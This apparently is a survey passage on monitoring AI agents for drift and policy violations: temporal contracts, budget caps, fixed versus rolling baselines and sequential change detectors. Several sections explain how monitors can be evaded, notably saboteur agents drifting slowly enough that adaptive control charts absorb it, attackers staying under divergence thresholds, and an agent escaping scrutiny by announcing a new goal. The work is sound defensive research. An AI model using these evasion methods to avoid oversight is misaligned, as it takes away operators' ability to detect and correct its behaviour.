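A temporal contract is a rule about a whole trace. Xiao and colleagues write these contracts in a formal logic and turn each one into a checker that updates after every call. A contract can require an order, such as a policy check before any refund, or limit a count. For example, if t is a transfer tool, the formula G(Cnt(t) ≤ 2) means that the number of calls to t is at most two at every point in the trace.

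A contract can also create a duty. Suppose the agent must eventually send a confirmation for every refund. After a refund, the contract's status is ACTIVE, because the agent may still send the confirmation. If the session ends without one, the status becomes FAIL. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duties before that happens.

An engine can do no more than remind an agent of an open-ended duty. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate which acts before execution can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some point in the trace. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not meet this condition. The gate cannot retract a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would obstruct an agent that was about to confirm it. If a stricter rule required the confirmation to be the next action, the engine could reject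 any other action, though the agent might still end the session without confirming.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which contains written procedures for seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. They used 40 tasks from each area and ran the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
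|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. These conditions favour contracts, because the researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that determine which tasks are forbidden. An operator with a vague or incomplete policy should expect worse results.

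The same contracts can check recorded traces. On τ²-Bench, Claude 3.7 reached the correct result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but never completed all four without breaking a rule. In almost all of its successful traces, it broke a ban on sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains correctly and compliantly on all four attempts. Because each verdict identifies a rule, an operator can tell a formatting fault like this from a serious breach.

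### Budgets on totals

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, apply contracts to total use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls, time and money. They describe a research system with no budget or stopping rule, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

Under an Agent Contract, a monitor adds up the agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent when the total reaches a limit. An agent may delegate work to others, but the combined budgets it gives them cannot exceed its own.

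Ye and Tan gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without it, the agents had no token limit and six rounds. Average use was 90% lower with the contract, at 3,461 tokens compared with 34,606. The standard deviation without the contract was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few runaway attempts probably account for much of the reduction.

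The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real drop in performance. The agents with contracts also received updates on their remaining budget, so the experiment does not separate the effect of enforcing limits from that of telling the agents about them.

In another experiment, three agents worked together on 50 research topics, and the delegated budgets never exceeded the total. In one trial the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens, over its limit of 40,000. This can happen because token use is known only after a model call finishes. A cap on the number of calls avoids this problem because the engine can count a call before running it.

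### A cap on email

The operator of the email agent could write this rule, which uses the format of Wang and colleagues with an invented check:

```
rule @cap_email
trigger send_email
check emails_this_week_at_least(150)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Once the agent has sent 150 emails in a week, the engine pauses each further email until a person approves it. Written as a temporal contract, the rule is G(Cnt(send_email) ≤ 150). ContrAgent's counters cover a single session, so a weekly cap would need a count shared across sessions, like the central record that Kaptein and colleagues propose. Ray uses a similar rule that caps daily transfers to each recipient and takes the date from a trusted clock.

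Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls a week. When 10% are emails, it almost never reaches the cap. When the share rises to 20%, it reaches the cap after about 750 calls, and the engine stops roughly 50 more emails that week. The same drift, which previously broke no rule, now produces violations nearly every week.

But this rule lacks some of the usual advantages of rules. It depends on a baseline, since the operator chose 150 because 100 was normal. In effect, it is a slow drift test with a fixed threshold. If the share rose to only 12%, the agent would exceed the cap about once in ten years, whereas the CUSUM designed for 20% would detect the change in about four weeks. A breach is also less informative, because it identifies the 151st email of the week, which may be perfectly useful, rather than whatever made the agent send more.

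A cap on email's share of tool calls, such as 15%, would adjust to busy and quiet weeks. It would need a minimum number of calls before it applied, because an agent that begins the week with an email has a share of 100%. An agent could also stay under the cap by making unnecessary calls to other tools.

Enforcement can change what an agent does. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a gate, using malicious instructions meant to divert the agent. On 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, and on five it succeeded only with the gate. Ray attributes those five successes to the way blocking changed the agent's later proposals. Similarly, an agent that reaches its email cap might start sending chat messages, which would be a new drift.

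### Rules that nobody thought to write

The main objection to relying on rules is that someone must foresee what could go wrong. Xiao and colleagues ran their contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe traces from SOPBench and caught 75% of them. Correcting the most influential input to the checkers raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that their contracts did not cover the remaining failures.

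Language models can help write rules, but the rules they write leave gaps too. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for a robot agent. About 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can write code could create its own function for sending email, which a rule on the official email tool would not cover.

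Some requirements are hard to turn into code even when an operator has foreseen them. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Most of those 93 needed only simple checks. The remaining 33 requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense.

Defenders of rules reply that an engine can block everything the policy does not expressly allow. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) runs an action only if it can derive permission from the policy and cannot derive a prohibition, so it would block a tool that nobody had considered. Hong and colleagues add that rules are easier to list for agents with a narrow job and few tools. They also show how to make a vague rule enforceable. For example, a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks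 for it could become a rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation".

Operators can also revise rules when something surprises them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping fast-changing limits in a separate "operating envelope" with its own version number, so that operators can change a limit without rewriting the whole contract.

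These replies work well for unforeseen kinds of action, but less well for the email agent, which is using a permitted tool more often. The operator would need caps on each tool, each common sequence and each type of argument to cover every such change. Somebody also has to notice that a change matters before the operator can write a rule for it, and a log of violations may not reveal the change. Fernandez states this limit formally in a non-identifiability theorem.

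### Enforcing a contract and certifying how often an agent meets it

Even a complete set of rules does not establish how reliably an agent behaves. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' framework, contracts contain hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. Enforcement restricts what the agent does, while certification puts a lower bound on how often it meets its contract.

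Enforcing rules on an agent's actions does not imply that the agent is reliable, or vice versa. A policy engine could block every email to an unauthorised address while the agent's messages became steadily ruder, breaching a soft constraint on tone. An agent could also earn a certificate of 99% reliability without an engine ever blocking a call.

A certificate applies only to the task mix, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced the evidence. If a provider replaces the model, the operator can keep enforcing the same rules, but the old certificate no longer applies. So although enforcement needs no baseline, a claim about how often the agent complies depends on those conditions staying the same.

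Certifying several agents together is also difficult because their failures can be correlated. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 6,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another that used the same model. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did. An operator who assumed that the failures were independent would greatly overestimate the value of a second copy of the model as a backup.

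One of their certificates uses an e-process that bets against the claim that the success rate is at or below a chosen level. The agent earns the certificate when the e-process's wealth reaches a threshold, and later evidence does not revoke it. In a test of the software, the agent kept the certificate through 340 consecutive failures. This is consistent with the statistical guarantee, which limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, but it means the certificate cannot be used to monitor drift.

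The framework has a separate drift score for that purpose. By default, it gives 60% of the weight to broken constraints and 40% to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between recent actions and a baseline. The doubling of email produces a divergence of 0.014 bits, which adds only about 0.006 to the score. Breaking one of ten equally weighted constraints would add 0.06, about ten times as much. An operator who wanted to detect permitted drift would do better to track the divergence separately.

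## The view that behaviour should be compared with a fixed baseline

A weekly cap of 150 emails makes sense only because the operator knows that the agent normally sent 100. On the fixed-baseline view, the operator should use that knowledge directly, by recording the agent's behaviour at the time of authorisation, never updating the record, and comparing all later behaviour with it.

### The case for a record that never changes

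Approval of an AI agent rests on evidence about how it behaved when it was new. If its behaviour later changes greatly, that evidence no longer supports the approval, even if the agent has broken no rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies this reasoning to the EU's AI Act and recommends monitoring an agent's behaviour against the baseline from its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a reassessment, in which the provider decides whether the change counts as a "substantial modification" under the Act.

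A fixed record also exposes slow changes. Suppose the email agent's share of email calls rises from 10% to 20% over 50 weeks, or 0.2 percentage points a week. An operator who compares week 50 with the original record will see that the share has doubled. Comparing each week with the one before will show almost nothing, because chance alone moves the weekly share by about one percentage point.

The same problem arises with agents that modify themselves. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, considers agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory and tools. Suppose an operator accepts any change that lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. If the operator compares each version only with its predecessor, ten changes could lower it by 20 points. Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss to two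 points.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

An operator with a fixed record needs a measure of how far current behaviour is from it. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) writes as

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the baseline distribution, Q is the current one, M is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent starts using a tool absent from the baseline, KL(Q‖P) is infinite. Comparing P and Q with M avoids this, and the result never exceeds 1 bit.

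In the email example, P is 10% email and 90% other calls, Q is 20% and 80%, and M is 15% and 85%. With logarithms to base 2,

KL(P‖M) = 0.1 log₂(0.10/0.15) + 0.9 log₂(0.90/0.85) = 0.0157

KL(Q‖M) = 0.2 log₂(0.20/0.15) + 0.8 log₂(0.80/0.85) = 0.0130

The average of the two is 0.0144 bits. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives a simple way to interpret this number. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the old and new behaviour, then shows us one call from the chosen behaviour. Our uncertainty about the toss starts at 1 bit, and seeing the call reduces it by 0.0144 bits on average. Although one call reveals very little, we can learn a lot from a thousand of them.

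Two samples of the same behaviour also differ by chance, so the operator needs to know how large a divergence chance can produce. According to *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit models, the divergence between two unchanged samples of m and n observations in B categories is approximately

⅛ (1/m + 1/n) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom

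in natural logarithms. For two samples of 1,000 independent calls, divided into email and everything else, chance produces a divergence above 0.0014 bits 5% of the time. The doubling of email produces ten times that. An operator who repeats the comparison every week needs a higher threshold, for the reasons that apply to any repeated test.

The formula also shows that a short baseline makes the test less sensitive. If the fixed record contains only 50 calls, the 5% threshold is about 0.014 bits, and the test would detect the doubling of email only about 60% of the time. Collecting more current calls would not lower the threshold, because the chance error in the fixed record stays the same.

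### Fernandez's theorem

Fernandez argues mathematically that rules cannot do the job of a baseline. Let A₀ be the set of traces that fit the behaviour authorised at the start. Membership depends on properties of the whole trace, such as its mix of tools. Fernandez assumes that the enforcement function g, which returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, has the form

g(τ) = h(V(τ))

where V checks each action in the trace τ separately, without reference to A₀, and h combines the results into a verdict.

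The theorem states that no function of g's verdict can determine whether a trace belongs to A₀. To prove it, we need only two traces with a verdict of 0, one inside A₀ and one outside. For the email agent, these could be a week with 100 emails and a week with 200. Every email complies with the rules, so both weeks get a 0, and any function of the verdict gives the same result for both.

This follows almost directly from the assumption. If the rules judge only single actions, and authorised behaviour depends on the whole trace, the verdicts will miss some departures from it. The proof uses a condition that the theorem doesn't state. If the authorised behaviour were "never call the delete tool", a rule on single actions would identify it perfectly. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that a trace outside A₀ breaks some constraint on the trace as a whole.

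Fernandez knows of no practical enforcement mechanism that violates the assumption. Temporal contracts do violate it, because they judge whole traces. A contract that capped email's share of calls, for example, would distinguish the two weeks. Fernandez accepts that the theorem would not apply to an engine that compared each trace with the baseline. The theorem therefore shows that an operator has to store some description of the authorised behaviour, but that description could be a rule instead of a frozen record.

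The record that stands in for A₀ also differs from it. The email agent happened to send 10% email at first, but nobody authorised that exact figure. Fernandez acknowledges that the method depends on how well the record captures what the operator originally agreed to.

### A deviation score in three parts

Fernandez's own monitor, the Invariant Measurement Layer, calculates

score = 0.40 × D_t + 0.35 × D_c + 0.25 × D_l

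D_t is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's tool use and the baseline. D_c is the average risk of the agent's tool calls, where each tool has a risk value between 0 and 1. D_l measures how far the average delegation depth has moved from the baseline, reaching its maximum of 1 at two standard deviations. A moving average then smooths the total.

The risk term doesn't compare anything with the baseline, so an agent that behaves exactly as it did at the start still has a positive score. In the simulation described below, the agent's score was 0.1535 over the first 50 steps, before any drift, and the alarm threshold was 0.20. More than half of the 0.1535 came from the risk term.

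This makes the score a poor measure of drift in the email example. In the simulation, the tool for sending messages has a risk of 0.6 and the safest tools have a risk of 0.1. If email has a risk of 0.6 and all other calls have a risk of 0.1, the published formula gives a score of 0.053 before the change and 0.076 after it, far below the threshold. If the agent stopped sending email altogether, the score would be 0.056, because the fall in risk would nearly cancel the rise in divergence. An operator who wants to know about both risk and drift would learn more from two separate numbers.

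### The simulations and workflow tests

Fernandez simulated three kinds of drift, each starting at step 50 of a 300-step run. In the first, the agent moved from safe tools towards moderate-risk ones. In the second, it delegated through longer chains, up to a depth of five. In the third, called context drift, it moved towards both moderate-risk and risky tools. Fernandez also ran a rolling detector, which compares recent tool use with the agent's own history instead of a frozen record.

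| Drift | Alarm at step | Final deviation score | Rolling detector's peak | Rolling detector's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | 256 | 0.217 | 0.388 | 0.270 |
| Delegation depth | 130 | 0.389 | 0.227 | 0.201 |
| Context | 258 | 0.213 | 0.334 | 0.295 |

No run produced a violation, because the agent had no forbidden tools and the limit on delegation depth was ten.

The alarms for tool choice and context came more than 200 steps after the drift began. This seems to be partly because the score averages over the whole run. The tool shares in the last 50 steps of the tool-choice run imply an average risk of 0.448, but Fernandez reports 0.3465, which is close to the average for all 300 steps. If the score does average over the whole run, a long record of normal behaviour would dilute any later change. After 10,000 ordinary calls, it might take thousands of unusual ones to move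 the score much, even with a frozen baseline. Comparing only recent calls with the baseline would avoid this.

Fernandez gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell whether a threshold of 0.20 is strict or lenient. The reported divergence for the undrifted steps, 0.15, is also surprisingly high. The chance formula above implies that two samples of 50 calls spread over six tools would differ by more than 0.08 bits only 5% of the time if behaviour had not changed. The software may have calculated the square root of the divergence, as some statistical packages do.

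In 1,000-step versions of the same scenarios, the alarms came at steps 794, 336 and 802. The alarms in the shorter simulations came at similar fractions of the run, which suggests that the same total drift was spread over more steps. Again there were no violations.

Fernandez then tested the monitor in two pieces of workflow software. On n8n, a tool for automating business processes, the score passed a threshold of 0.30 nine steps after the drift began and ended at 0.403. Fernandez calls this a real-agent validation, but the results list a random seed, so a script probably generated the events. The final score also doesn't match the three components reported at the end, which give 0.316 with the published weights, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

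The other test used LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Across six runs, the score passed 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the drift began. A mock model, rather than a language model, chose the tools using probabilities that Fernandez had set. Both tests show that the monitor can run inside ordinary agent software, but they don't show how it performs on an agent whose behaviour varies for reasons the experimenter doesn't control.

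### How a rolling reference absorbs drift

The rolling detector finished with a higher score than the frozen one in two of the three simulations. Fernandez attributes its earlier peaks and later declines to contamination, in which drifted behaviour enters the history and moves the reference towards it, shrinking the difference. For tool choice, the rolling score peaked at step 261 and had fallen by almost a third by step 299. Fernandez expects it to approach zero eventually.

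The decline fits this explanation, but the comparison doesn't settle which detector is better. The scores have different scales, since divergence makes up only 40% of the frozen one. A fair test would set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate and compare their detection delays. The 1,000-step runs could have shown the rolling score fading, but Fernandez reports only the frozen score for them. The frozen score clearly won on delegation depth because the rolling detector tracked only tools, but a rolling detector could track delegation depth too.

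The email example shows absorption more clearly. When the share rises by 0.2 points a week, the divergence between the first two weeks is about 0.000008 bits, less than a hundredth of the 0.0014 that chance often produces. By week 50, the divergence from the original record is 0.0144 bits. A reference updated every week would therefore miss this change, which is obvious when measured against a frozen one.

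A longer rolling reference can catch slower declines, but it still misses the slowest ones. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that compares each run with the past seven days, and those seven days with the past 30. The second comparison raises a warning when the seven-day average quality score is at least one point below the 30-day average. The midpoints of the two periods are about 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline must be about 2.6 points a month to trigger this warning. A slower decline would not trigger it, however long it lasted.

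### A baseline for each goal

A frozen record can raise alarms for the wrong reasons, such as a change in the agent's mix of tasks.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a separate baseline for each of the agent's goals. The email agent would have one baseline for research, with 5% email, and another for customer service, with 25%. A change in the mix of work would then affect neither comparison. When the agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and the external context support the declaration. Without this check, an agent could escape scrutiny by announcing a new goal.

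MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for tool use and sequences of events, and a rank-based test for quantities such as response time. It treats drift as a risk factor, not a violation. For example, if a trading agent's position sizes keep drifting while its goal stays the same, MI9 might limit them until a person reviews the case. A separate component checks rules over sequences, such as a requirement that a manager approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. MI9 is another practical system that doesn't meet Fernandez's assumption.

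The researchers tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations. They give no separate result for drift detection, so we don't know whether using a separate baseline for each goal reduces false alarms in practice. Separate baselines also require more data, because every goal needs a record long enough to be reliable.

### When the operator has to replace the record

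Operators will eventually want to change the agent on purpose, and comparing the new version with the old version's baseline would then raise constant alarms. Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which test evidence about an agent expires, and they list setting new baselines among the tasks that continue after deployment.

Lonkar proposes a way to update the reference without losing track of the original. Before a new reference replaces an old one, it must pass a "bridge test" on fresh data, showing that it is worse than the old one by no more than a set tolerance. The tolerances add up. If an operator replaces the reference three times with a tolerance of one point each, and allows the current agent to be two points worse than the latest reference, the agent can be at most five points worse than the original. The guarantee holds with a chosen overall probability, such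 as 95%, provided the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same.

Lonkar's method is for capability scores, and so far only statistical simulations support it. An operator could apply the same idea to drift in tool use by keeping every retired baseline and comparing the current agent with the first baseline as well as the latest. The comparison with the first would show the cumulative effect of the approved changes.

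### Rath's stability index

Rath also starts from a fixed baseline. The twelve measures in the Agent Stability Index fall into four groups: consistency of responses (30% of the index), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries (20%). The last group includes output length and the rate of human intervention. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. Rath calculates it over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

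The baseline has only 20 interactions. If each contained a single tool call, an estimated email share of 10% would have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points. The baseline also isn't entirely fixed, because the measure of tool selection compares sliding windows of behaviour.

Rath simulated 847 workflows and found detectable drift, defined as an index below 0.85, after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable workflows and 50.6% in drifted ones. These results reflect the simulation's assumptions about how agents deteriorate, not observations of deployed agents, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls the study empirical and Rath's own limitations section refers to observation windows of up to 18 months. The simulated link between drift and human intervention is also partly circular, since intervention is one of the twelve measures that define drift.

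### Testing repeated play against a strategic benchmark

Neither Fernandez nor Rath gives a false-alarm guarantee. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives one for a test against a fixed reference, which comes from game theory instead of past behaviour. The test checks whether agents that interact repeatedly are behaving consistently with some Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could increase its average payoff by switching to another action while the others carried on as before.

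Suppose two shops use agents that repeatedly choose a high or low price. If both keep prices high although either would earn more by undercutting the other, they are not in equilibrium and may be colluding. In each round, the test calculates

X = actual payoff − payoff from the alternative action

with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. It then multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1 − λX, where λ is the size of the bet. If an agent earned 0.5 and would have earned 0.7 by undercutting, X is −0.2, and a bet of λ = 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.1. In equilibrium, X is zero or positive on average, so the gambler cannot expect to make money.

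The test runs one such bet for every action of every agent, which makes four bets for the two shops. To keep the lifetime probability of a false alarm below 5%, it raises an alarm when any gambler's wealth reaches 4/0.05 = 80. The best λ depends on how much an agent would gain by switching, which is unknown, so the test averages over all values of λ between 0 and 1. The average time to an alarm is at most about 2,300 rounds if the gain is 0.2 per round, and at most about 10,200 if it is 0.1. Actual delays may be much shorter.

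An alarm from this test doesn't necessarily mean drift, because agents that had never been in equilibrium would also trigger it. The test would miss a move from one equilibrium to another. It also requires knowing what each agent would have earned from the actions it didn't take, which an operator may need a model of the market to estimate.

Gauthier and colleagues also describe a test closer to drift detection, which checks whether an agent still follows a known strategy (a set of probabilities for its actions in each situation). For the email agent, the bet is the same likelihood ratio as in CUSUM. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the average delay is at most about 83 calls if the email share is 20% from the start of the test. Because the probabilities can depend on the situation, the test could use different email shares for research and customer service, much like MI9's separate baselines.

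The experiments used simulated games, including a simple version of soccer on a grid. As predicted, halving the size of a deviation made detection take about four times as long. The researchers knew the original strategy exactly, but the operator of a language-model agent has to estimate it from a record. If the operator estimates the share of email at 10% when it is really 12%, the limit on the lifetime probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 21%.

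## The view that the monitor should adapt

A fixed baseline is useful only while normal behaviour stays the same. Supporters of adaptive monitoring argue that normal behaviour keeps changing for legitimate reasons, so a monitor with a fixed baseline will raise useless alarms. They add that nobody knows what form a future change will take, so a measure chosen at the start may miss it.

A monitor can keep up with changes in normal behaviour by updating its baseline. Finding changes that nobody anticipated is a different problem, which a monitor can address by learning what to measure while keeping the baseline fixed.

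### Why normal behaviour moves

People give language models different work over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that, over the study period, conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot came to have about 1.5 times as many user messages, and the messages became about 1.5 times as complex. In WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, information gathering fell from 22.7% of use to 11.3%. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured shifts in users' prompts in 192 real-world settings and found that larger shifts over time tended to come with worse performance. A monitor that ignored all such shifts would therefore miss some real problems.

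Agents also change as they gain experience. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that distils its experience into reusable memory. Over five repeated runs, its running time and token use fell substantially, while those of the comparison agents stayed fairly stable. This improvement would look like drift to a monitor that compared later runs with the first.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so recording a new baseline at each release would not have accounted for it.

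Sometimes there is no normal period to record. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accumulated history can degrade a model's answers from the first turn of a conversation. Any baseline taken from such a conversation, fixed or rolling, would already include some of the decline.

### Control charts that follow the agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, update the baseline for groups of agents that learn from one another. At each time step, their monitor sends every agent the same questions and converts the answers into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. It then measures how much the answers differ between agents and between time steps, and reduces these differences to one number per step, S(t). Steps at which the group as a whole behaves similarly get similar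 numbers.

The chart raises an alarm when S(t) falls outside the limits

μ(t) ± k σ(t)

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of S over a reference window, and k sets how strict the chart is. A fixed chart always uses the same early window. An adaptive chart uses the last w values, adding the newest and dropping the oldest at each step. If the values are independent and normally distributed, a chart with w = 200 and k = 3 gives a false alarm at about 0.3% of steps.

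Helm and colleagues tested both charts on a simulated group of five agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the other ten, such as "What is the weather today?", had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent began with a different subset of the answers in its memory and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, so in this simulation an agent had to keep changing to do its job well.

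The fixed chart took its limits from steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, S drifted below the old average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although no agent was misbehaving. The adaptive chart's limits moved with S, and S mostly stayed inside them.

### How slow drift escapes

The researchers then turned one of the five agents into a saboteur. From step 400, it answered some questions with a fixed irrelevant phrase, and the share of such answers rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, S jumped and the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with S and it rarely raised an alarm. Yet the other agents' accuracy fell steadily and settled at a lower level than after the fast attack.

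They repeated the experiment 100 times under each of three conditions: no attack, a rise over 100 steps, and a rise over 800 steps. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple lookup rule. With k = 5, the 800-step attack was nearly indistinguishable from no attack.

A rolling reference absorbs drift. Helm and colleagues prove that after a sudden, lasting shift in the average of S, the probability of an alarm is back at the ordinary false-alarm rate w steps later, once the shift has filled the window. Adding up evidence with CUSUM does not solve the problem if the reference still rolls, because a patient attacker can keep each step's deviation below the CUSUM's allowance.

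A gradual rise also widens the limits, because it spreads out the values in the window. Suppose the email agent's share of email calls rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, and a chart with k = 3 uses the past 20 weeks. The latest share is then about 2.1 points above the window's mean, but the upper limit is more than 4.5 points above that mean, compared with about 2.9 if the share were not rising. A steeper rise could set off an alarm when it began. But once a rise at any constant rate fills the window, the latest value is on average less than two standard deviations above the mean, so only chance variation can push it past the limit.

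Helm and colleagues also prove that a group of saboteurs can move S by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the alarm probability as close as they like to the false-alarm rate. The proof keeps the expected number of bad answers constant and spreads them over more and more windows, so their total effect stays the same while the change in any one window shrinks towards zero. The theorem requires enough saboteurs and assumes that normal values of S are independent and come from a stable distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails even in their own simulation.

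Simulations of up to 100,000 agents suggest that the danger depends on how the agents are connected. In one network of 100,000 agents with about 1,000 contacts each, 100 saboteurs spread the false phrase to the memories of 57% of the other agents, and there were fewer alarms than in matched runs without saboteurs. With ten saboteurs and about nine contacts per agent, the phrase reached 1% of the others. These simulations used 500 questions. With 50 questions, a single saboteur spread the phrase to all the other agents in networks of every size, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 agents or more.

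Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. This is plausible for a monitor that measures only how far behaviour has moved, because learning and sabotage can move it equally far. An operator can still limit the damage by also comparing the agents with a frozen record, using a high threshold. This comparison would trigger a review only after a large total change, while the adaptive chart would be used to detect sudden changes.

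The method also needs more work before it can run live, because Helm and colleagues calculated S from all the time steps, including later ones. A live version would have to set its scale from an early reference period, and an attacker active during that period could distort the scale.

### RiskGate's sliding windows

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a different adaptive monitor, RiskGate, for agents that carry out transactions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls with learned reference distributions. RiskGate builds these references from running counts for each customer type, and relies mainly on the overall counts when a type has little data. For tool calls, a customer type's own counts get half the weight once they include 300 observations.

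RiskGate sets a threshold by simulating 5,000 windows from the reference and taking the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. With two comparisons, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% per check. But RiskGate repeats the check every time it evaluates an action, so the probability of at least one false alarm keeps growing.

For a window of 200 calls divided into email and everything else, this threshold would be about 0.03 bits. A rise in email from 10% to 20% of calls produces a divergence of 0.064 bits, so RiskGate would probably detect it once the new behaviour filled the window. It would then block the agent's action, even if every email complied with the policy. An operator who expects permitted drift might prefer an alarm that alerts a person to review the change.

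RiskGate also learns which of several thresholds works best. It scores each threshold on its past decisions, giving less weight to older decisions and penalising a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly. Feedback may be slow, since a fraud investigation can take months. A separate control loop can tighten thresholds immediately but can never loosen them, so an attacker cannot use it to weaken detection. If the loop tightens them too far, a person or the slower learning process has to correct the mistake. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that a skilled attacker could still keep the divergence just below the threshold.

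They report no measured detection or false-alarm rates. In a worked example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 limit that would require a second approval. The divergence in tool calls reaches about 0.002 bits, far below the example's threshold of 0.085. A separate rule on sequences of transfers blocks the fifth transfer.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector that updates its reference more cautiously. It compares prompts with examples of normal and abnormal ones, and users label each alert as correct or false. Prompts that caused false alerts become candidate examples of normal use, which the system tests against the original set before adopting them. Labelling takes users' time, and they may label an alert wrongly. But drift that never causes an alert cannot enter the reference, as it can with a rolling window.

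### Sensitivity and breadth

An operator who updates the baseline must still choose what to measure. Suppose the email agent sends as many messages as before, but their content changes. Tracking the share of messages that mention refunds would quickly reveal a change in that share but would miss a change in tone. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* points out that a detector aimed at one feature has no guarantee of catching a change that leaves that feature intact.

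The operator could instead represent each message as a vector, called an embedding, and measure its distance from the average vector of the old messages. This distance would respond to many kinds of change, but ordinary variation in topic and length could hide a small change. Zhou and colleagues call this the sensitivity–breadth trade-off.

A measure that works for one model may fail for another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the researchers developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected deliberately introduced drift in only 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

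### How monitoring-by-betting works

Zhou and colleagues let the monitor search for a narrow measure as data arrive. Their method, monitoring-by-betting, begins with a calibration set, a fixed sample of behaviour from before any change. For the email agent, this might be 30 old messages. The monitor waits for an initial batch of new messages before placing any bets, so that it has something to learn from. After that, it repeats four steps for each new message:

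1. **Choose a function.** Using only the new messages received so far, the monitor guesses when a change might have happened. It then trains a classifier to tell the messages after that point from those before it. The classifier gives any message a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the message resembles the suspected new behaviour.
2. **Place a bet.** The monitor bets that the next message will score higher than the calibration messages do on average. In the experiments, the stake was always 0.5.
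3. **Compare.** When the next message arrives, the monitor subtracts the average calibration score from the message's score. The result is the return on the bet.
4. **Update.** The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 plus the stake times the return, using the e-detector recursion to allow for a change at any time. It then adds the message to its training data and starts again. An alarm follows when the wealth reaches the desired average run length.

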